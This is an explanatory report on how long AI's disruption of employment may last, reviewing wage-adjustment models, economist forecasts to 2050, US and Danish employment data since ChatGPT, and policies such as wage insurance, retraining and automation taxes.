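Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They told respondents that someone who loses a job normally takes about three months to find another, then asked how long it would take a person who lost a job to AI in 2030 and had to change occupation. The median answer was about eight months. The middle half of answers ranged from between four and five months at the low end to about 20 months at the high end.

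To use these answers in the model, the researchers assume that the search discount falls in proportion as the search gets longer. By that rule, the substantial scenario corresponds to a search of a little over six months and the extreme scenario to one of almost 13 months, so the public's expectation lies between them. But the question covered only finding a job, not returning to the old level of pay.

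### A wage gap with a half-life of one year

When employers want fewer cognitive workers, wages can fall until everyone keeps a job, or wages can hold up while some people lose theirs. Korinek and colleagues let wages fall gradually. Each month they work out the wage at which employers would hire everyone still attached to cognitive work, including laid-off workers who have not found another job. They call this the clearing wage, and the actual wage moves part of the way toward it:

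gap after one year = rigidity × gap at the start

The gap is measured in logarithms, relative to the clearing wage, which everyone would earn if workers could move freely. The formula holds exactly only while the clearing wage is constant. All three scenarios use a rigidity of 0.5, which gives a half-life of one year. The half-life is 2.4 years at a rigidity of 0.75 and 6.6 years at 0.9.

If the clearing wage drops to 20 percent below the current wage and stays there, pay falls over the next year by about 11 percent if rigidity is 0.5, 5 percent if it is 0.75 and 2 percent if it is 0.9. Until pay reaches the clearing wage, employers want fewer workers than there are. The gap between the two wages can also close as people leave for other occupations, which raises the clearing wage.

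Economists have no agreed value for this rigidity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests a figure near 0.9. The pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, which suggests a much lower figure. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 partly because AI would be a large, visible and permanent shock, and pay cuts became common in earlier large shocks, such as those of 2009 and 2020. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify choosing one year over two or three.

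They therefore ran the model again with other values.

| Rigidity | Half-life of the wage gap | Unemployment, substantial | Unemployment, extreme | Cognitive wage compared with no AI, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 3.1% | −42.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 4.6% | 11.9% | −11.5% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 years | 4.9% | 13.9% | −2.9% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 5.2% | 15.2% | +2.8% |

In the substantial scenario, the choice makes little difference by 2030. In the extreme scenario, with the same AI, unemployment ranges from 3.1 to 15.2 percent depending on the choice, and from 2.6 to 24 percent among cognitive workers.

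The top row shows that unemployment alone can be a misleading measure of recovery. When wages adjust instantly, unemployment is below normal, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI.

Lengthening the half-life from one year to 6.6 years raises unemployment from 8.1 to 11.4 percentage points above its normal level, which is much less than a proportional increase. This is probably partly because the scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so most of the displacement is recent when the model stops. One year after a single shock, half of the wage gap remains with the shorter half-life and 90 percent with the longer one. After five years, the shares are 3 percent and 59 percent. Most of the effect of slow adjustment therefore comes after 2030.

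### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues don't extend the model past 2030, largely because it covers only cognitive tasks and robots may improve quickly. AI is still spreading when the model stops, so the results don't show how long the disruption lasts. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 8.1 points above normal at the start of 2030. If AI stopped displacing workers then and the gap closed with a half-life of one year, the recovery would add about 12 point-years of unemployment (percentage points of the labor force above normal, summed over the years). With a half-life of three years, which is closer to past recoveries, it would add about 35.

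In every scenario, the model's economy eventually returns to a normal unemployment rate of 3.8 percent and equal wages for both groups of workers. The model also assumes that nobody gives up looking for work, so everyone who loses a job stays unemployed until hired. It therefore can't reproduce what happened after the 2007–2009 recession, when unemployment in the hardest-hit places came back down partly because people had left the labor force.

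In the model, displaced workers' earnings also recover too easily. People who change groups earn the full wage of their new occupation immediately, whereas real displaced workers often earn less for decades. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are 33.6 percent higher than they would have been without AI, because labor is scarce there. A laid-off manager who becomes an electrician therefore earns about 50 percent more than former colleagues who kept their jobs.

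The model also leaves out the further job losses that can follow when laid-off workers spend less. If a city's law firms and banks lay off a fifth of their staff, its restaurants may lose customers and lay off cooks. In the model, demand for cooks rises because the economy as a whole is richer. A recession caused by the layoffs would raise unemployment and leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

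Wages also depend on how quickly investment adjusts. Workers get more of the gains if investors can quickly add the machines and data centers that AI needs, but if capital is scarce, more goes to its owners, as Allen thought happened in early industrial Britain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at past rates would provide, but argue that data centers draw on a world market and take only a year or two to build. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but it is 9.2 percent lower if capital grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price.

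Several of these choices make the disruption look shorter or milder, but the model is not optimistic throughout. The search discounts have the opposite effect. The substantial and extreme scenarios use half and a quarter of the historical value, respectively, so workers find it much harder to change occupations than they did in the 2010s. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

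### Economists' forecasts to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute worked with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities on a survey that looks much further ahead. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on it.

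Respondents gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind. With rapid progress, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

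| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Labor force participation, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 47% | 60.7% | 57.0% | 5% | 6% |
| Rapid | 14% | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6% | 6% |
| Overall forecast | – | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5% | 5% |

The overall forecasts are close to recent trends. Economists expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. They expected labor force participation, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025, to continue its long decline. Their participation forecast was lower than the Congressional Budget Office's, which is about 62.2 percent for 2050. Most of that difference has little to do with AI, because economists expected only 59.2 percent even if AI progresses slowly.

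Economists expected powerful AI to change little by 2030, most often because they thought businesses would take a long time to adopt it. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They expected people to use generative AI in about 10 percent of working hours in 2030 and 40 percent in 2050. If adoption is faster, these forecasts will be wrong because economists misjudged the shock, as the Federal Reserve did in January 2009, and not necessarily because they misjudged the speed of recovery.

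### Why the long decline matters

The gap between the slow and rapid rows, 2.2 points in 2030 and 4.2 points in 2050, gives a rough estimate of AI's own effect on participation. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same comparison to attribute to AI roughly half of the decline by 2050 under rapid progress, or about 10 million workers. The comparison is imperfect because the two scenarios would probably also differ in ways other than AI progress.

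Economists expected the 2.2-point gap in participation to nearly double by 2050. If they thought of AI as a single shock from which participation recovers with a half-life of three years, they would have expected almost none of the gap to remain. Their forecast is strong evidence against the claim that economists always assume a quick return to the old equilibrium.

But this doesn't show what half-life they had in mind, because AI could keep pushing people out of work after 2030. A steady 4.2-point gap could mean that about 1 percent of adults leave the labor force because of AI each year and return with a half-life of three years, or that 0.2 percent leave each year and return with a half-life of 15 years. Some of the decline may not be disruption, because some economists may, like Chandar, expect people in a much richer country to choose to work less.

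The forecasts suggest that these economists expected AI to reduce employment mainly by moving people out of the labor force. The unemployment rate alone would not show this, since they expected it to be only 6 percent even with rapid progress. With 55 percent of adults in the labor force and 6 percent of those unemployed, about 52 percent of adults would have a job, compared with 56 percent under slow progress. These estimates are crude because they combine medians from separate questions.

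They were also very uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Economists expected about as much disruption as the other groups did. For the same scenario and year, the median forecast for participation was 54 percent among AI specialists, 54.6 percent among superforecasters and 57.7 percent among the public, though the AI specialists expected higher unemployment, at 8 percent. In a separate panel that answered the same questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. But the panel's economists also forecast 55 percent participation in 2050.

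The respondents may not represent economists in general. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121 of them. Nearly all of the economists in that group study AI, growth or technological change. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but they couldn't adjust for how worried respondents already were about AI when they agreed to spend a day on the forecasts.

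### Forecasts that hold everything else equal

Economists can reply that many of these projections are estimates of what AI would do if nothing else changed, not forecasts. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and give no probabilities for them. Chandar described the *Wall Street Journal* panel's answers in a similar way.

Calling the result a scenario is a good defense when a war or a financial crisis upsets it, but that defense doesn't cover the speed of adjustment, which is part of the calculation. An economist who assumes that half of a wage gap closes each year has taken a position on how long the disruption lasts.

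Acemoglu's estimate is about productivity, so it can't be criticized for expecting too quick a return to normal. That criticism applies to anyone who cites a small productivity gain as a reason to expect little disruption. AI can displace many people while making the economy only slightly richer, if it does their work for only slightly less than they cost. In one variant of their model, Korinek and colleagues combine the AI assumed in the substantial scenario with scarce capital, more automation, no new tasks and greater difficulty finding work. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

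The charge that economists underestimate how long AI's disruption of work will last is partly right for the main scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. These scenarios assume that wages adjust with a half-life of one year, which is at the fast end of the values they tested, apart from instant adjustment. They also assume that displaced workers' pay recovers as soon as they are hired. But Korinek and colleagues published results for slower wage adjustment, so readers can check how much the forecasts depend on that speed.

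The claim that economists underestimate how long the disruption will last fits the survey's participation forecasts least well, because they show a loss that is still growing after 20 years. The claim is harder to judge from the unemployment forecasts, because a rate of 6 percent under rapid progress could mean that economists expected displaced workers to find jobs quickly or expected many of them to stop looking.

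The charge that economists underestimate how long the disruption will last fits best when someone predicts the next five or ten years with a model that assumes full employment. That assumption may be sensible for 2075, but it rules out the unemployment that a worker who loses a job in 2027 could face in 2028.

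## What employment data show about AI since 2022

Economists now have more than three years of employment data from the period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The data give a reasonable idea of which workers AI may have affected so far, but a much poorer idea of how long the effects will last, partly because the largest measured gap is still growing.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

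The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, here an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do.

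Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

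When the study first appeared in August 2025, it reported a relative decline of 13 percent. That figure came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting whole firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the later figure of 19 percent. By the simpler measure used for the later figure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by 4 points in 11 months. The model's estimates still show a relative decline, but they have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the model.

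The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people use AI more as a collaborator. The results also held when the researchers left out technology firms or accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

There are still good reasons to doubt both the size of the gap and its cause. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only by about 9 points after adjusting for education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, or the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The exposed occupations had also gained about 13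 points on the others by mid-2020, so about 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost since then only reversed that gain.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. In that survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with a plausible range from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The comparable loss in the ADP data is 13.2 points. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. They write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

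The study can't show how long individual workers stay behind, because it follows an age group rather than the people in it. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026, so almost everyone in the original group had left it by then. If the gap at ages 22 to 25 lasted ten years, it could mean either that each new cohort starts late and then catches up, or that each one falls behind for good.

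### Danish workplaces and the mix of occupations

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* therefore used surveys to ask about use directly, covering 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. It linked the answers to administrative records and compared how earnings and hours changed for those who adopted AI chatbots and those who did not.

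Two years after ChatGPT's release, there was no detectable effect on either. The updated version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), rules out effects larger than 2 percent. The earlier version also found no detectable effect for early-career jobs or for people who used AI intensively.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark, similar to the declines in the ADP data. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that these declines are not strongly linked to which firms adopted AI. If AI were directly replacing junior staff, we would expect the firms that use it to have cut junior jobs the most.

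*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired more slowly. Comparing adopters with other firms can miss part of the effect, because a manager who has not bought any AI tools may still leave a junior post empty, expecting software to do the work by next year.

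The Danish results are strong evidence against a large, immediate effect on people whose employers adopted chatbots, but two years is too short for a slow adjustment to show up, so the results are weak evidence about the next ten years. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had already reorganized tasks and that some adopters had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to change average earnings.

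Studies of the whole labor market have found little change. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, had found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An analysis from Brookings looked at the share of workers in each occupation. Over three years, those shares had changed at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, and the change had not sped up since ChatGPT's release.

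The mix of occupations can stay stable even if young workers lose many jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers is therefore less than 0.7 percent of all jobs in the sample. In the transition that Adão and colleagues studied, employment in computer-intensive occupations took decades to respond, so a pace of change like that of the early computer era does not suggest a short disruption.

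### The missing office jobs

The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report is from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people "not being hired in the first place", rather than to layoffs.

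The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth trend assumed. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that twice as many jobs were missing. He looked at a somewhat larger group of industries, including finance, information and professional services, and extended their 2015–2019 growth of 1.9 percent a year. Assuming 1.4 percent instead lowers his estimate of three million by more than a million.

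Extending a past trend also assumes an equilibrium, because it treats the old path as normal for employment. This assumption can affect how long a disruption appears to last. If employment in Levanon's industries stays flat, the shortfall grows by about 700,000 jobs a year because the trend keeps rising. Levanon argues that the gap from a temporary disturbance should narrow as conditions stabilize, and that this one is widening. But the gap would also widen if these industries had permanently settled into slower growth for reasons unrelated to AI.

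Levanon's argument from timing is stronger. Employment in these industries had almost returned to its old trend by late 2022, then began to fall behind even though output kept growing. That makes it harder to blame the pandemic alone. Still, according to the November report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall it reports. Berger warns against using employment in broad industries to judge AI's effect, and notes that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year.

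### Why missing hires are hard to see

Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts. Each year a quarter of them quit or get promoted, and the bank normally hires 25 replacements. Then it decides that AI can do some of the work, and from then on it hires only 15 a year.

| Years since the bank cut hiring | Junior analysts | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 83 | 0 |
| 3 | 77 | 0 |
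| 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Eventually | 60 | 0 |

The bank ends up with 40 percent fewer junior jobs without dismissing anyone. The ADP data fit this pattern. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. The employment gap between the two groups opened because hiring fell more in the exposed occupations.

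The unemployment rate misses many of these lost opportunities too. Of three graduates the bank would once have hired, one might take a restaurant job, another might go to graduate school and the third might keep applying to banks. Only the third counts as unemployed. Even that person would not appear in unemployment figures for financial analysts, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job.

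This may partly explain why Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in a study that Brookings describes, found that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left someone looking for work, that would add almost a percentage point to the US unemployment rate. But there are 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere, so many of those people are probably working, perhaps for less pay, as happened to many young women after cities switched to dial telephones.

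The bank changed its hiring only once, but its shortfall grew every year. The gap in the ADP data could likewise have widened from 15 to 19 percent without AI's effect on hiring getting stronger. Interest rates could still be the original cause, since a gap can keep growing after rates peak if employers keep hiring at the lower level.

Newer data should help settle this, because nobody stays in the 22-to-25 age group for more than four years. If employers made a single lasting cut in early 2023, the gap should stop widening by about early 2027. If it is still widening well after that, hiring has probably fallen further.

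### Measures that would reveal persistence

Nobody can estimate the half-life of the 19 percent gap until it starts to close, and a reliable estimate will take years after that. Two years after it began to close, the gap would be 12 percent if its half-life were three years and 16 percent if its half-life were eight years. That 4-point difference would be very hard to detect, because the ADP estimate that compares the most and least exposed occupations has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. After five years the two gaps would be 6 and 12 percent, which would be easier to tell apart, but still not with certainty.

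Following the same people over time would show much more. The table gives rough dates, based on how long the effects of earlier disruptions took to become visible.

| Measure | Data needed | Likely date of a useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time until displaced workers find a job | About 2 years after the job loss | 2028, for people displaced in 2026 |
| Earnings after job loss | Several years before and at least 5 years after; 10 to 20 to show whether the loss is permanent | 2031 at the earliest, for people displaced in 2026 |
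| Later careers of people who started work in 2023–2026 | About 10 years after they start | 2033 to 2036 |

Two years should be enough for the first measure because even the more pessimistic members of the public in Korinek and colleagues' survey expected a job search to take about 20 months. The count has to include people who stop looking, because leaving them out would make the average search look shorter. Researchers also need to know why people lost their jobs, and employers' explanations are unreliable. Brookings notes that a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit to having hired too many people.

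Earnings take longer to judge because early figures can be misleading. If Jacobson and colleagues had stopped after one year, the Pennsylvania workers they studied would have seemed headed for a full recovery. Davis and von Wachter still found losses 10 to 20 years after a layoff, so a permanent earnings loss from an AI-related layoff in 2026 might not be clear until the 2040s.

A bad first job may matter mostly because it delays promotions, so its effects take years to measure. The Burning Glass Institute used more than 10 million career paths from the past decade to study how starting in a job below one's qualifications affects later earnings and progress. A similar study of people who started work in 2023 would have to wait until 2033. It should compare them with earlier cohorts and also with people of the same age and education who entered occupations less exposed to AI, because the pandemic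 disrupted the schooling of many recent entrants.

The ADP data could provide an earlier hint. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 5 points relative to the least exposed fifth, though this estimate is not clearly different from zero. People who were 22 in 2023 will start to join this age group in 2027, and the gap should stay small if they have caught up by then. A wider gap could mean that they missed their chance to enter these occupations, or that AI has begun to replace more experienced workers. Distinguishing between the two would require records that follow individuals.

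## Policies for a transition of unknown length

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent work on AI's economic effects. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, compared the profession's position to driving in fog (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Governments still have to choose how long to help displaced workers, because most policies for them have a set duration.

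### What six months of benefits cover

Social insurance payments usually last six months to a year, according to AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*. For example, a worker who loses a job paying $5,000 a month might receive half that amount in benefits for up to six months. The table compares these benefits with the lost earnings.

| Time out of work | Pay in the new job | Earnings lost | Benefits | Share covered |
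|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Same as before | $15,000 | $7,500 | 50% |
| 8 months | Same as before | $40,000 | $15,000 | 38% |
| 3 months | 20% lower for five years | $75,000 | $7,500 | 10% |
| 8 months | 20% lower for five years | $100,000 | $15,000 | 15% |

The typical member of the public in Korinek and colleagues' survey expected the search to take roughly eight months. A worker who searches for that long goes two months with neither pay nor benefits. But a worker who quickly takes a lower-paid job has the least protection, even though they would count as a success in unemployment figures. Doubling the length of the benefits would not help them, and it would raise the share covered in the bottom row only from 15 to 20 percent.

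Long unemployment is also expensive in the United States because many people get health insurance through their employer. Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment program. People who lose a job can keep their old coverage by paying the employer's share as well as their own, or buy a private plan. Coverage that cost $1,500 a month would use up 60 percent of the benefit in the example.

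Insurance programs give even less to people who were never hired. A graduate who can't find a first job has no earlier wage to insure, and AI Frontiers notes that many freelancers and gig workers don't pay into these programs and can't expect anything from them. Much of the effect on young workers since 2022 seems to have come from reduced hiring, so insurance against layoffs would miss many of the people affected so far.

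### Wage insurance, retraining and local aid

The most encouraging evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program with the longest history of helping displaced US workers, according to Equitable Growth (2026). It has offered training and other help, including wage insurance, which Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job received half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, usually up to $10,000 in total.

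Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the program shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, or almost four months, and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites an estimate that the wage insurance raised the probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent. The program largely paid for itself, because people who went back to work sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

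The subsidy gives people a reason to take a lower-paid job sooner. If someone who used to earn $60,000 a year accepts a job at $48,000, the program pays them $6,000 a year until it has paid $10,000, which takes 20 months. Starting that job four months earlier would earn them an extra $16,000 in wages, so an earlier start could explain most of the gain in earnings. Wage insurance may shorten a disruption as well as compensate people for it.

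Wage insurance might work less well if AI displaced a whole occupation at once. An insured worker who takes a job quickly may just be taking it in place of another applicant, and then total employment hardly changes. The payments are also short compared with the losses. For the workers in the table whose pay stays 20 percent lower for five years, $10,000 would replace a sixth of the $60,000 they lose after finding work.

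Retraining has a weaker record. According to Meyers and Besanko's *Adjusting to Automation*, only 37 percent of the people who received training through Trade Adjustment Assistance found work in the occupation they trained for, though some of the skills may have been useful to the others in different jobs. Research cited in Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) finds mixed results for programs meant to help people return to work, and AI Frontiers points out that nobody is sure which industries workers should now train for.

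Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how long the new occupation lasts. A displaced worker might have a choice between starting a $48,000 job now and training for a year to earn $60,000. If the course costs $12,000, the total cost including lost pay is $60,000, which takes five years of higher earnings to recover. The training may suit a 35-year-old but not a 62-year-old, and it would be a poor investment for anyone if AI took over the new occupation within three years.

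Aid to places may not reach the people who lost work there. The areas hit by Chinese imports eventually regained their jobs, but mostly by employing newcomers, so a subsidy for employers in a struggling town could look successful without helping the town's displaced workers. It could also end much too early. If the local employment gap has a half-life of 18 years, as Amior and Manning's estimates imply, more than four fifths of it remains after five years unless the aid itself speeds up the recovery. Meyers and Besanko quote a Brookings recommendation to do more for people who want to move to areas with more opportunity. That would help those who leave, though some local jobs would disappear with them.

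Germany's short-time work program, Kurzarbeit, replaces part of the pay of workers whose employers have cut their hours. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. The program is useful mainly when jobs are likely to come back. If software has permanently replaced a job, the program would only delay the layoff, although the employer could use that time to train the worker for different work.

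### Proposals from 2026

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes a new kind of insurance for workers whom AI displaces. Its cost would depend heavily on how many years it pays. A forecast by Goldman Sachs economists implies that AI will displace roughly a million US workers a year if the losses are spread evenly. If all of them took jobs paying $12,000 a year less, and the government covered half of the difference, the bill would be as follows.

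| Years of coverage per worker | Cost in the first year | Yearly cost once the program is full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 5 | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| 10 | $6 billion | $60 billion |

The three versions cost the same in the first year, so no one could tell from early spending which one the country had committed to. The longer versions would cost less than the table shows if workers' pay recovered over time, and more if displacement sped up.

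Other proposals and programs assume that most people will eventually return to ordinary jobs. Third Way, a think tank, recommends longer unemployment benefits during disruptions, along with training and federal wage insurance. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run jobless benefits and retraining. Gina Raimondo has raised $500 million for another program, RAISE US, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. That would be $500 each for a million displaced workers, so the fund can test new approaches but could not pay for a national program.

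Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well. Edwards suggests letting people choose public employment instead of benefits, for example with the Census or an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service program. Representative Greg Casar wants a mass employment program funded by a tax on AI (Casar 2026). Public jobs suit a years-long shortage of private ones because people can stay in them until other employers are hiring.

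Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, but if it leads companies to adopt less AI, it will raise less money for the jobs program. Senators have proposed other ways to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and different tax treatment for AI data centers, while Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use. Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies.

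Shares of this kind could pay people indefinitely, even without a recovery. So could a universal basic income, which gives everyone the same amount whether or not they work. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects that supporters pitched basic income as a way to accept permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it, and argues that full employment should be the goal. A permanent payment to everyone would be an expensive way to help displaced workers if most of them could find good jobs within a few years. But if many could not, the government would still need to create jobs to reach full employment.

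### Slowing adoption to match retraining

Governments could also give workers more time by slowing the spread of AI. The Inter-American Development Bank published the model behind this argument, by Levy Yeyati, in April 2026. In its main example, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of jobs, whatever the speed of adoption. The number it takes over each year follows this equation:

share of jobs automated per year = 0.35 × speed × a × (1 − a)

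Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, and job losses peak when a is 0.5. At a speed of 0.15, the peak comes after about 20 years, when 1.3 percent of workers lose their jobs in a year. At a speed of 1, it comes after about three years, when almost 9 percent do.

Displaced workers then try to retrain, and about a fifth of those waiting succeed each year. Others give up and never return to the labor force:

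share giving up per year = 0.02 + 0.12 × crowding − 0.15 × wage

The share of waiting workers who give up each year can't fall below zero. Crowding is the number of newly displaced workers divided by the number who finish retraining in the same period. The wage is pay in the jobs that AI can't do, relative to its starting level. Suppose the wage has fallen to 0.95. If one person joins the queue for each one who finishes retraining, nobody gives up. If two people join for each one who finishes, about 12 percent of those waiting give up each year. In that case, more than a third of the people leaving the queue are leaving work for good.

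About 19 percent of displaced workers eventually leave the labor force permanently if adoption is slow, compared with 42 percent if it is fast. Labor force participation therefore ends at 93.2 percent of its starting level in the slow case and 85.3 percent in the fast one, even though AI has taken over the same jobs in both.

Levy Yeyati calculates that the best speed is 0.36, and compares it with an illustrative market speed of 0.90. In the model, companies go too fast because no company has a reason to consider how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. But the paper's range for the actual speed, based on surveys of AI adoption, is 0.3 to 0.6. The best speed falls inside that range, so the model doesn't show that companies are adopting AI too quickly now.

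The result also depends on the judgment that a year of permanent exit from the labor force does five times as much harm as a year of unemployment. If the two were equally harmful, the best speed might be no lower than the market's. The main version of the model also leaves out new kinds of work, and adding them weakens the case for slowing down.

Slower adoption postpones the gains from AI. If 5 percent of the eventual automation has happened at the start, automation in the model passes the halfway point after about three years at a speed of 0.90 and about eight years at 0.36. Over the whole transition, the economy loses the equivalent of five years of the full gain at the slower speed. If AI eventually raises output by 10 percent, the cost is half of one year's output, or $15 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. If AI raises output by 2 percent, the cost is $3 trillion. These totals exclude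 what the additional people still in work would produce.

Better retraining would avoid some of this cost. In the model, the best speed of adoption is higher when programs can retrain people faster, so a government could expand retraining first and then let adoption speed up. Levy Yeyati argues that retraining places do far more good if they are created before job losses peak than after. Companies that retrain their own staff also help, because those workers never join the queue for retraining. However, the model assumes that retraining leads to a job, and the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives some reason to doubt that.

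### A temporary tax on automation

Beraja and Zorzi make a different case for slowing automation, based on displaced workers' difficulty borrowing. These workers' incomes usually fall sharply and then partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later income to pay the rent now, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. Suppose automation costs such workers $100 this year and brings them $110 next year. That is a gain at an interest rate of 5 percent. Someone facing eviction might reasonably refuse the trade, but a company deciding whether to automate considers only the interest rate.

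The government could in theory solve this by giving or lending displaced workers enough money. Beraja and Zorzi assume that it can't do so fully, and instead calculate the best tax on automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to happen instead of 16.

| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of spending | For someone who spends $50,000 a year |
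|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$400 |
| Other workers | −0.19% | −$95 |
| New generations | −0.08% | −$40 |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% | – |

These figures already account for the loss of output. To give the average worker whose job is automated the same benefit through wage supplements, the government would have to pay about $20,000 per worker, far more in total than it budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance. But the overall gain is small and depends heavily on the model. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent, twenty times their later estimate.

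In both models, companies automate too fast, but the best speed differs. Levy Yeyati recommends a speed at which automation reaches its halfway point in about eight years. Beraja and Zorzi find that even the untaxed speed of 16 years is too fast. They matched their model to US occupational wages since 1980, so it reflects earlier and slower waves of automation. A legislator setting a tax would get very different advice from the two papers.

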